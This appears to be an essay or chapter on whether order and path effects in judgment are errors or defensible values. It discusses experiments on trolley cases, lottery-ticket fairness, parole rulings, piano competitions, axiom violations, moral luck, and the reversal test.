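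In two experiments reported in *The relationship of the outcome and procedural fairness* (Tyler, 1996), some people assessed a procedure before they knew its outcome and others assessed it afterwards. Knowing the outcome didn't change what people meant by a fair procedure, but it did lead them to give procedural fairness less weight when they evaluated the decision maker. This could be sensible, since the outcome gives them more information about the decision maker.

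Details irrelevant to a case may also change how strongly people react to it. In *Justice and the human alarm system*, Van den Bos, Ham and colleagues (2008) showed people an exclamation point before asking them to judge an accurate or inaccurate procedure, and reported that it made their judgments more extreme. Many experiments with such subtle cues have failed to replicate, so this one needs more caution than the others. If the effect is real, it is a clearer error than an effect of order, because nobody would defend giving a procedure more weight because of a punctuation mark.

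Early information doesn't always influence judgments more than later information. Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, gave people three tasks and deliberately caused problems that slowed them down. A supervisor refused to let some of them explain these problems on the first, second or third task, but listened on the other two. An early refusal lowered judgments of fairness more than a late one, but only among people whom the researchers had encouraged to identify with their work group.

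The peak-end rule would suggest the reverse, because a refusal on the last task makes the ending worse. However, these workers lived through the refusals, so changing the order in which they learned of them also changed what happened to them. If the supervisor ignores a worker at the start, the worker may spend the next task wondering whether anyone will listen, which is a reason to mind an early refusal more.

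### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that professional philosophers were no better than two comparison groups at resisting order effects in moral judgment, even though many philosophers compare imaginary cases for a living. Some pairs of cases differed only in luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home without harming anyone. Others contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own.

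In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order effect would disappear under any of several conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes.

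In Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, a person shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, a person pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
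|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Order affected ratings of Switch the most. People judged Switch more harshly after condemning Push, but most people who first approved of Switch still condemned Push. As a result, 45% gave the two scenarios the same rating when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first.

Expertise did not reduce the order effect. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about these problems were no less susceptible to the order effect.

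Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants and were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but the order affected them just as much.

The effect of order survived reflection, but this does not show that philosophers would stand by it. The participants reflected only on the boxcar scenario. Nobody told them that people judge the switch more harshly after the push and asked whether they wanted to revise their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume that philosophers would not endorse the influence of order, but acknowledge that an effect this persistent among experts could turn out to be rational.

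They considered one such possibility for another part of the study, about how wording affects choices. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the problem was worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when it was worded in terms of lives saved.

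David Mandel has argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600. On that reading, the two descriptions refer to different programmes, so it makes sense to choose differently. But people who had already answered a similar problem with the opposite wording chose the gamble at rates closer to 50%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that Mandel's explanation predicts the same choices whether a problem comes first or second, because its wording is the same. The order effect is therefore evidence about whether the effect of wording is a mistake.

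### Learning from an earlier case

In reply to this research, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood say that an earlier case can be evidence. Someone who thinks about the hiker may realise that saving the most lives isn't all that matters, and then see the person on the sidetrack differently. She has learned something, much as a doctor learns from one patient and treats the next differently. Horne and Livengood argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that if every such influence made a judgment unreliable, we would also have to distrust memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning, which are sensitive to order in the same way.

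There is some evidence that people learn from single cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, gave people a dilemma in which almost everyone rejects the action that would save the most lives. Participants then became less confident in the general principle of saving as many lives as possible. The drop was still present several hours later, when a passing mood would probably have worn off.

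Learning could also explain why order affects judgments about Switch more than judgments about Push. Suppose a woman is almost certain that pushing the hiker is wrong but unsure about the switch. If she notices that the two cases are alike, she should adjust the opinion she holds less firmly. She would then judge the switch more harshly if she had considered the push first, but considering the switch first would hardly make her more lenient about the push.

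However, if this woman judges the switch first and then thinks about the push, she should go back and change her verdict on the switch. Participants in the trolley experiment could not do this, because they rated each case before they saw the next. The 3.2 for Switch therefore came from people who had considered one case, and the 4.2 from people who had considered two.

An experimenter could separate learning from error by having everyone read both cases, in one order or the other, before rating either. If order matters only because people learn from the earlier case, both groups should give Switch about the same average rating, because both have read the same cases. Any remaining difference would be what Horne and Livengood call a genuine ordering effect. Collecting all the ratings at the end is better than asking people to revise earlier ones, because people may stick to their first answer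 to look consistent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to this test when they asked participants who had judged all the cases whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Switch second. The two groups had considered the same cases, so learning from different evidence can't easily explain the gap.

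But in 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a slight difference in the opposite direction and not a clear one. Only 66 philosophers in the later study were in conditions like the original ones and hadn't heard of the earlier research, which is too few to rule out a gap of the original size. So there is strong evidence that order changes verdicts given along the way, but only weak evidence that it changes what philosophers think once they have seen everything.

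Even if the final ratings agreed, they could all be wrong, because people can learn a bad lesson from a vivid case.

Bayes' rule provides a second test, which Sarnoff calls prior sufficiency. Someone's latest belief should contain everything she needs from her earlier evidence, so two people who now hold the same belief should respond the same way to new evidence, however they arrived at that belief. For moral cases, one could give a new case to readers who reached the same view of the switch by different routes. A single rating wouldn't be enough to match these readers, though, since two people can both answer 4 while one is sure and the other is guessing.

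### Prices that people have got used to

Economists have found a form of order dependence that is harder to classify. Holger Herz and Dmitry Taubinsky (2018) first had proposers and responders trade in small markets. In some markets, two proposers competed for one responder, which pushed offers up. In others, two responders competed for one proposer, which pushed offers down. Everyone then played the same ultimatum game in pairs, without competition.

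Responders who had got used to high offers demanded more than responders who had got used to low ones. Their experience had changed which offers they were willing to accept. Better forecasts of what other players would offer can't fully explain the difference, because rejecting an offer costs responders money whatever they expect from others.

The earlier trades weren't part of the division she was now judging, but they affected her verdict, which looks like an effect of presentation order. If she learned that the experimenter had picked her market at random, and that people in the other market were happy with much less, she might feel that her standard was arbitrary.

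She might also defend it. Many ideas of a fair price or wage come from what people usually pay, and a tenant who objects to a sudden rent increase relies on past transactions in much the same way. An offer well below the usual level can also show contempt, so a responder may reasonably want to refuse it. What counts as usual depends on where she has traded, so the same value leads her to different verdicts after different experiences.

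Explaining both markets to everyone before the final game would help distinguish these readings. A responder who had treated past offers as evidence about what is normal should then respond more like the other group, since both groups would know about both kinds of market. One who cares about being treated no worse than before would have no reason to change her responses. But someone whose sense of fairness had drifted towards familiar numbers might not change hers either. The experimenter would then have to show her the drift and ask whether she wanted to correct it, and she might sincerely say no.

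### Pianists who draw lots

Researchers can also look for order effects in records of real decisions. The twelve finalists of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels play on six consecutive nights, two each night, in an order drawn by lot. Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels found in *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) that the order still systematically influences the final ranking, with those who play later tending to do better.

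The lot is what makes this informative. Let $q$ be how good a pianist is, $k$ the slot in which she plays, and $f(k)$ the effect of that slot on her score $s$, so that

$$s = q + f(k) + \text{noise}.$$

If strong pianists could choose to play late, high scores for late slots might just reflect their talent. With a random draw, the average of $q$ is the same for every slot in the long run, and so

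$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid k] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid k'] = f(k) - f(k').$$

An average difference between slots therefore can't come from the pianists' merit. Any one competition may still have its best pianists at the end by luck, so researchers need to combine results from many competitions.

Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation* (2003), used eleven consecutive piano competitions to study how a high ranking affects a career. Successful finalists tend to have better careers, but this could be because they are better pianists. The draw for playing order helps separate these explanations because it changes rankings without changing talent. Suppose pianists with good slots finish two places higher on average and later make one more recording than pianists with bad slots. Each place would then be worth about half a recording, provided that the slot affects careers only through the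 ranking.

Ginsburgh and van Ours concluded that a high ranking brings later success, whatever the pianist's ability. The order in which pianists perform during a week of concerts can therefore affect their careers for years.

The effect of the draw doesn't show that the jurors misheard anything, however. Finalists all play a new concerto with the same orchestra, which may play it better by the last night. If so, the late performances would really sound better, and the jurors would be judging the music correctly in a competition that was unfair to whoever played first. The jurors may also understand the concerto better by then, which would give them reason to reconsider their early marks. Playing the recordings to a new jury in a shuffled order would help separate these explanations, since any advantage that came from the orchestra would remain and any that came from when the first jury heard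 each performance would disappear.

Experts may still be less susceptible than other people. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion* compares Eurovision Song Contest national finals judged by experts with those decided by the public, and finds that factors unrelated to quality, such as running order, influenced the experts less. It claims only that experts apply their own standards more successfully, not that those standards are better. This avoids a dispute about taste, but it assumes that neither group's standards include a song's place in the programme.

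Musical experts seem to have an advantage here that ethicists did not have in the boxcar dilemma. This may be because a song's slot provides little information about the song, whereas considering one moral dilemma can change how someone understands another. If so, expertise would help people ignore order when it is irrelevant without stopping them from learning.

### Parole before and after lunch

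In a 2011 study, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who presided over parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after each break. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier option of leaving things as they are.

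If this is right, the pattern is an error in every sense except false belief. No judge would say that a prisoner deserves to stay in prison because lunch is late, and that would not be a good reason. But the boards didn't draw lots to set the order of cases, as the competition in Brussels did, so something else may explain the pattern.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported in the same year that a board usually tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within each group. Prisoners without a lawyer won about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with one. The success rate would therefore fall towards the end of a session even if the judges never got tired. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account, but they could adjust only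 for differences that appeared in their records.

Andreas Glöckner raised another problem in 2016. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took about 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for the others. A judge who can guess from the file how long a case will take may avoid starting a long one just before a break.

Suppose a judge has 30 minutes, refusals take 5 minutes, releases take 7.5, and she never starts a case she can't finish. She can reach a sixth case only if the first five were all refusals, and she then has just enough time for another refusal. The sixth case is therefore always a refusal, even though she is no stricter at the end of the session than at the beginning. Glöckner's simulations suggested that this kind of planning could account for a good part of the drop, and that the original study had overestimated the effect of tiredness.

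Requiring the judges to hear cases in a random order would solve both problems, because late cases would then be no weaker or shorter on average than early ones. If the judges still refused more prisoners before lunch, the cause would be a case's position in the session.

But a random draw can't show that such an effect is a mistake. Suppose a popular school puts its applicants in random order and admits the first hundred. A child's position strongly affects whether she gets in and has nothing to do with her ability, so the records would look like an extreme version of the piano competition. Yet the admissions officer hasn't made an error, because the school intended the order to decide who gets in.

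The order of play is meant to have no such role in the piano competition. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* starts from the view that the way organisers run the event should affect the ranking as little as possible. Few musicians would disagree, but this is a view about the purpose of a competition, which data on rankings could not confirm.

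## Experiments built to tell a value from a mistake

Drawing lots for the running order of a piano competition can show that playing late raises a pianist's score, but not whether the jurors would want it to. The organisers could learn more by offering to shuffle recordings of the performances before each juror hears them. A juror who accepts presumably doesn't want the order to affect her scores, while one who refuses may think it should. Some researchers have designed experiments around offers and questions like these.

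### Twenty lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They describe a lottery with ten red tickets, ten blue tickets and one cash prize. Household A already holds all the red tickets but did nothing to earn them. Someone must divide the blue tickets between A and an equally deserving household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has a 50% chance of winning.

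Suppose the person dividing the tickets then learns that a blue ticket has won, but not which one, and may divide the blue tickets again. Most people now give five to each household. This also looks fair, because the red tickets have lost and A would otherwise have no chance. But if she was always going to do this, A's chance at the start was

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34,$$

because A wins whenever a red ticket wins and half the time when a blue one does. She meant to give the households equal chances and gave A three times B's chance.

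Her first choice is fair ex ante, meaning it equalises chances before anyone knows anything about the draw. Her second is fair ex post, meaning it equalises the chances that remain. Andreoni and colleagues wanted to know whether people who switch from one to the other are failing to carry out their plans or doing what they meant to do.

They considered three kinds of person. A time-inconsistent consequentialist cares only about each household's chances, but she reassesses them whenever she learns something. Before the draw, she would see her later switch as spoiling her plan. A rule-follower applies a simple principle each time she acts, such as that "the ethical course of action is to impose equality" when chance has given people unequal claims. She sees no conflict between her two choices. A resolute chooser, like Machina's mother, counts the risks people have already run and sticks to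 her first decision.

The first two behave the same way in the basic task, so Andreoni and colleagues added two tests. In one, they let people give up the later revision. In the other, they asked people before the draw what to do with the blue tickets if a blue one won.

| | When she learns that a blue ticket won | If she can give up the chance to revise | If she must plan before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
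| Time-inconsistent consequentialist | Splits the blue tickets evenly | Gives it up, if she foresees that she will switch | Leaves all the blue tickets with B |
| Rule-follower | Splits the blue tickets evenly | Keeps it | Splits the blue tickets evenly |
| Resolute chooser | Leaves all the blue tickets with B | Doesn't mind either way | Leaves all the blue tickets with B |

The predictions about planning depend on the fact that assigning the blue tickets already decides who gets the prize if any particular blue ticket wins. If someone is then asked what she wants done if a blue ticket wins, a consequentialist, who cares only about chances, should see the same question and give the same answer. A rule-follower may treat it as a new question because it directs her attention to a situation in which only the blue tickets matter.

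### What people did with the tickets

In the experiment, 702 people at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets for real donations between poor Kenyan families. In each task, two families shared 20 tickets, and the charity GiveDirectly paid $10 to the family with the winning ticket. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets, for example giving eight to one family and two to the other, and the subject divided the remaining ten. Subjects saw photographs of the possible recipients but didn't know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

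Some subjects divided their tickets before learning anything about the draw. Others first learned that one of their own tickets had won. The second group equalised the families' overall chances 34 percentage points less often and split their own tickets evenly 35 points more often. Subjects who did both kinds of task switched back and forth between the two ideas of fairness, and their earlier tasks had little effect on their choices.

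Andreoni and colleagues then unexpectedly let subjects revise their decisions. Subjects who had so far seen only tasks of the first kind revised 68.3% of these decisions. Across the four main groups, subjects switched from equal overall chances to an even split of their own tickets in 44.3% of decisions. In another 17.2%, they chose equal overall chances and kept that choice, as a resolute chooser would. Practice did not make the switch less common.

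We could learn little from these choices if subjects didn't care how they divided the tickets. To check whether they cared, the researchers offered to increase the donation if a subject gave all her tickets to the family she had treated less favourably. Subjects turned down an extra 10 cents 75% of the time. An extra $5 would have raised the donation by half, and they still turned it down 47% of the time. Many evidently cared a great deal about equal chances.

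In a questionnaire afterwards, nearly everyone who had switched said they were trying to equalise the chances both times. When asked about their revisions, some wrote "Same as before". Nobody mentioned a conflict between the two choices.

### Giving up the chance to revise

For the commitment test, 72 subjects first went through four rounds in which they could revise, to let them notice their own habits. In four more rounds, they could say they definitely wanted the chance to revise, definitely didn't want it, or didn't care. They chose commitment 40.6% of the time and flexibility 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent 29.2% of the time.

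Andreoni and colleagues doubt that this means more people wanted protection from their later selves than wanted to follow the rule, because the subjects with the most reason to want protection rarely chose it. Subjects who had switched from ex ante to ex post fairness at both opportunities in the early rounds had the most to gain from commitment, if they regretted switching. They chose commitment only 17% of the time and flexibility more than half the time. Subjects who had never revised anything chose commitment more than 65% of the time, though they had nothing to protect themselves from. They probably wanted to avoid entering the same decision twice.

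People who kept their flexibility revised 85.4% of their decisions, compared with 65.3% in the rounds before anyone could commit. If they had kept it only because they wrongly expected to stick to their plans, they should have learned otherwise from their own behaviour in the early rounds.

This reading is convincing for most of the switchers, but not all. The typical switch was from equal overall chances to an even split, and the offer of commitment reduced it from 36.8% of decisions to 17.4%, so some people who would otherwise have switched must have accepted the offer. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that some subjects were probably time-inconsistent. The groups are also small, because the 72 subjects are divided by their earlier behaviour. In a second version with 79 subjects, commitment and flexibility were almost equally popular, at 36% and 34%, and roughly 80% of those with a preference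 would not give it up for an extra 25 cents on the prize.

The planning test avoids the problem of people committing for convenience, because everyone has to give instructions. Forty-six subjects first divided their tickets and later said what should happen if one of their own tickets won. They asked for an even split of their tickets in 57% of these plans and for equal overall chances in only 16%. Among people who revised after hearing the news, the figures for final choices were almost the same, at 53% and 15%.

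If people's resolve failed in the moment, we would expect them to plan one thing and do another. But most of these subjects planned in advance to do what others did on the day. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for following a simple rule, even though someone who judges only by overall chances would call the results inconsistent.

### A stable rule can still be a mistake

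Andreoni and colleagues call the rule naive and distinguish two possible senses. The rule may be philosophically naive, because people count the red tickets when they first divide the blue ones but ignore them when they plan for a blue winner, and nothing obvious justifies the change. Or people may be cognitively naive, in which case their preference rests on a logical error, the failure to see that the two questions have the same content.

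The researchers have some evidence against a mere lapse. In a version with less to work out, people divided a sum of money instead of tickets, and a coin toss decided whether their division or a fixed one would apply. The pattern was similar. They say the question needs more work, and they can't tell whether people were thoughtfully applying a value or following a habit.

The experiment therefore provides good evidence against one kind of error, failing to do what one planned, but much less evidence about whether people would disown the rule if they understood it. A researcher could investigate that by showing each switcher a sheet reading "A: 75%, B: 25%" and asking whether she wanted to keep her plan. She would be defending a path-dependent value if she said that only the families still in the running mattered to her, and reporting a mistake if she said "That isn't what I meant."

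She might also change her mind after seeing that the rule, applied without limit, would support Benjamin's demand for another toss. Most people presumably think a lottery has to settle the matter at some point, so they need a further principle about when to stop.

The same uncertainty matters for policy. Many people think it is fair to offer everyone health insurance at a reasonable price while they are well and let them choose whether to buy it. Once some of the uninsured fall ill, the same people may want insurers to cover them at ordinary prices, which gives healthy people less reason to buy insurance. Andreoni and colleagues use this example to suggest that voters may agree to changes that undermine policies they had favoured beforehand. Whether the voters have made a mistake depends on whether they would still support both steps after seeing them together.

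### Showing people that they broke their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted people with conflicts of this kind, using choices between money lotteries. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which principles they wanted to govern their choices. To give the answers real consequences, they offered to use each principle to make a choice for the subject in a situation she hadn't yet seen. If she declined, she would choose for herself.

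About 85% of subjects accepted a typical axiom on these terms. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenter, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules.

People who had accepted an axiom as one they wanted to follow broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then showed subjects each broken axiom beside the choices that broke it. Subjects could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything alone.

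In 468 conflicts between subjects' lottery choices and an axiom they had accepted, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom 13% of the time, and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time. These rates differed widely between axioms.

| Axiom | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
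| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick one option from three, still pick it when one of the others is gone | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change which is better | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better | 34% | 16% | 47% |
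| Dominance: prefer a lottery with better chances of doing well at every level | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Subjects who break the first three axioms mostly treat it as a slip. They do so less often for independence, the axiom that Machina's mother breaks by wanting to toss a coin, and least often for dominance, although 90% of subjects had wanted to follow dominance, more than for any other axiom. It is hard to believe that half of these conflicts reflect a considered wish for worse odds. Subjects may not have understood how the axiom applied, or may not have bothered to work it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue, since subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, although this difference was not statistically significant.

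It is important that the design lets people revise either the axiom or their choice. Sen's polite diner takes an apple when there are two but not when there is only one. If he took the test, he might accept the axiom about irrelevant alternatives in the abstract, because he wouldn't be thinking about manners. On seeing that the axiom required him to take the last apple, he could reject it and keep his choice. If he were allowed to change only his choice, the experimenter would wrongly record his good manners as a mistake.

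### Does the test invite consistency?

People who have just said that they want to follow a rule, and then see that they have broken it, may change their choices only to avoid looking foolish. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral language and by making it as easy to drop the rule as to change the choice. The opposite rules also provide some evidence against this explanation, because people who had accepted one of those and then broken it changed their choices to fit it only 20% of the time.

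The evidence is less reassuring for independence. In a shorter online version with 500 people, subjects changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people conformed because they had come to understand independence, one might expect the better reasoners to be more inclined to conform, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

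*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* raises further criticisms. Putting sensible axioms next to absurd ones may make the sensible ones look better than they are. A bare statement of an axiom doesn't show people why they might want to break it. Subjects who never accepted an axiom had no chance to revise their choices in light of it, so the original results leave out many of the people most likely to reject it on purpose.

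The paper reports a new version of the experiment that removes the absurd axioms, calls the remaining axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and lets everyone revise everything. The new version also lays out the lotteries so that people can see what they would have won with the other choice. One pair looked like this, with each column's chance at the top.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
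| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance favours the first. But someone who picks the first and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she has a reason to violate dominance.

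In this version, people accepted the axioms less often, at rates from about 40% to 83%. Of the violations researchers could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of each.

However, these figures probably overstate how often subjects deliberately reject an axiom. The researchers call a violation intentional if the subject breaks an axiom, doesn't endorse it at the end, and still breaks it after a chance to revise their choices. Subjects who were bored or didn't understand the axiom could meet this definition by never endorsing it and never changing their choices.

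In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyse existing data and run a new experiment with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the standard axioms, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

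So when someone who understands the conflict corrects their judgment, that is fairly good evidence that the judgment was a mistake. A refusal to correct it is much harder to interpret. For the contest jury, the principle would be that identical performances deserve identical marks, whatever their slot. A juror who endorsed this principle and then changed her marks would probably be correcting an error. If she kept her marks, she would need to explain why before anyone could call her preference for late performances a value.

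### Two mothers, judged apart and together

An experimenter can also present two cases side by side without stating any rule. Kneer and Machery did this in *No luck for moral luck* with a question about luck. In one case, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing by the bath while she answers the phone, and returns five minutes later to find him drowned. In the other, Beth does the same but finds her son where she left him.

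This reverses the usual pattern of path dependence, because the same conduct leads to different results, whereas the permit applicant faces the same result after different conduct. But an observer faces a similar problem, since people's verdicts depend on something that may or may not matter to them.

Some people read about only one mother, and others read about both before rating each. The table gives the difference between the average ratings of Anna and Beth as Cohen's *d*, which measures that difference relative to how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

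| Question | Difference when people judged one mother | Difference when people judged both | Share of those judging both who rated them the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it to leave the child? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy was she? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How permissible was it? | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people who saw both mothers thought the two had acted equally wrongly and deserved equal blame. In a further study, more than 80% of people agreed that the two should receive the same verdict on wrongness, blame and permissibility, but only 52% agreed that they should receive the same punishment.

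Another study helps to explain why the separate judgments differed. Readers of Anna's story put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, while readers of Beth's put it at 47%. Anna's readers were also more inclined to say that she should have realised how high the risk was, but they did not think she had known more than Beth. Kneer and Machery conclude that the outcome changes how risky the behaviour looks, which changes how careless the mother seems.

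An accident can be evidence of danger, so it can be reasonable to raise one's estimate of the danger after hearing about an accident. But carelessness depends on what the mother could have known before she left the room. Someone who reads both stories can see, as the separate judges could not, that the two mothers faced the same situation, and so has no reason to call one more careless than the other. This also agrees with several earlier surveys, in which clear majorities denied, when asked in the abstract, that luck should affect moral judgment.

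Punishment is different, because about a third of those who saw both mothers still wanted to punish them unequally. They may think a death calls for a response that a narrow escape doesn't, which would be a value. Or the horror of Anna's story may still have been affecting them.

### When comparison distorts

Judging cases together can create errors as well as remove them. A shopper who sees two televisions side by side may pay a lot more for a slightly sharper picture, though she would never notice the difference at home with only one screen. The psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this distinction bias in 2004. Similarly, a reader who compares two refused permits may give great weight to the length of a hearing, though neither applicant would have complained about it if they had seen only their own case.

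Comparison can also hide differences that people care about. A reader who sees two stories that are identical except for their endings may take them as a test of fairness, and rate the mothers the same because she thinks a fair-minded person should. Kneer and Machery always put Anna first, so a reader who had just condemned Anna may have repeated the rating for Beth to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect with the runaway boxcar, where people were more likely to rate two cases the same if the worse one came first. Reversing the order of the stories for half the readers would show how much the order mattered.

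Even if an experiment reliably shows that people want to treat two cases alike, it doesn't show how they want to treat them. The readers might think that those who judged only Anna were too harsh, or that those who judged only Beth were too lenient.

Judgments made by comparing cases may not always deserve priority, either. As Kneer and Machery point out, people in ordinary life rarely see an actual case beside one that ended differently. A judge sentencing Anna, for example, doesn't also see Beth's case. This is arguably why the judge needs the comparison, and the argument is strong for blame, because comparing the cases corrects the judge's estimate of the risk. The argument for trusting a comparison is weaker when it only makes one feature stand out.

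### Asking about a change in the opposite direction

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to detect status quo bias without a laboratory. Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. It is a form of path-dependent error, since the option people favour depends on where they started.

In a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others, most people in both groups preferred the service they already had. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% wanted the reliable kind.

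Bostrom and Ord don't treat every preference for keeping what one has as an error. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have become fond of their gifts, and keeping something for that reason is not irrational.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone objects to raising some quantity. We then ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she objects to that too, she implies that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This could be true, but most points on a scale aren't peaks, so she needs to explain why the present level is one.

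Suppose a city gives each permit applicant a 20-minute hearing, and an official opposes both 15 minutes and 25. He would have a good answer if he explained that applicants can't present their plans in less time and that longer hearings would delay everyone else. If he can say only that hearings have always lasted 20 minutes, we would suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level of human intelligence against proposals to increase it. Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, which might justify the United States keeping its old units of measurement. The risks may be too great. Or someone may hold that we should benefit only people who will exist anyway, and that a radically enhanced person would be somebody else. Bostrom and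 Ord argue that all four defences fail for intelligence, but accept that such defences can succeed elsewhere.

### Reversing the change twice

The double reversal test is meant to address objections about the drawbacks of making a change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether people should poison the water again to stay as they are.

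Suppose the original level is 100, the poison takes away 5, and the therapy adds 5.

| | Original level | After the poison | After the therapy | After the poison goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned water | 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| Clean water | 100 | – | 105 | – |

Almost nobody would put poison back in the water to return from 105 to 100. Bostrom and Ord infer that 105 is better than 100, and therefore that the therapy would also have been good if the water had always been clean. Someone who objects to enhancement only in the second row seems to object to the direction of the change rather than its result.

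The inference is powerful if only the result matters. But the two rows reach 105 by different paths, and a person who cares about the path can accept one and reject the other. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that the value of a state might depend on how it came about. They mostly set this possibility aside, which is reasonable because they are discussing consequences, but it means we can't use the test on its own to decide whether a dependence on history is an error.

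For example, two sisters might want to keep the garden wall their late father built at the height he chose. Soil then builds up against the wall and hides the lowest row of bricks, so they add a row at the top. When rain later washes the soil away, the wall is one row higher than he built it, and they leave it. That doesn't mean they should have added a row in the first place, because they were willing to repair his work but not to improve on it.

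The sisters' answer may be good, but a clever person could make up a similar story for almost any habit. As with Broome's test, someone still has to judge whether the history is a reason or an excuse. Both reversal tests also work best for quantities that can go up or down by small amounts, and they help little when the question is whether to hold a hearing at all.

The table below describes a dependence on history as passing a test if people keep it, plan for it or can defend it.

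| Test | What the experimenter asks | What passing suggests | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Do you want to give up the chance to let later events change your decision? | Someone who has seen her own habit and keeps the chance to act on it doesn't regard it as a lapse of will | People may commit to save trouble, or keep their options open without expecting to switch |
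| Planning in advance | What should happen if you later learn this? | The switch is part of what she intends | The same faulty reasoning can produce both the plan and the later choice |
| Conflict with an endorsed rule | Your choice breaks a rule you accepted. Do you want to change the choice, the rule or neither? | If she understands the conflict, keeps the choice and drops the rule, the choice may express a value that the rule left out | She may conform to look consistent, or change nothing because she is tired or confused |
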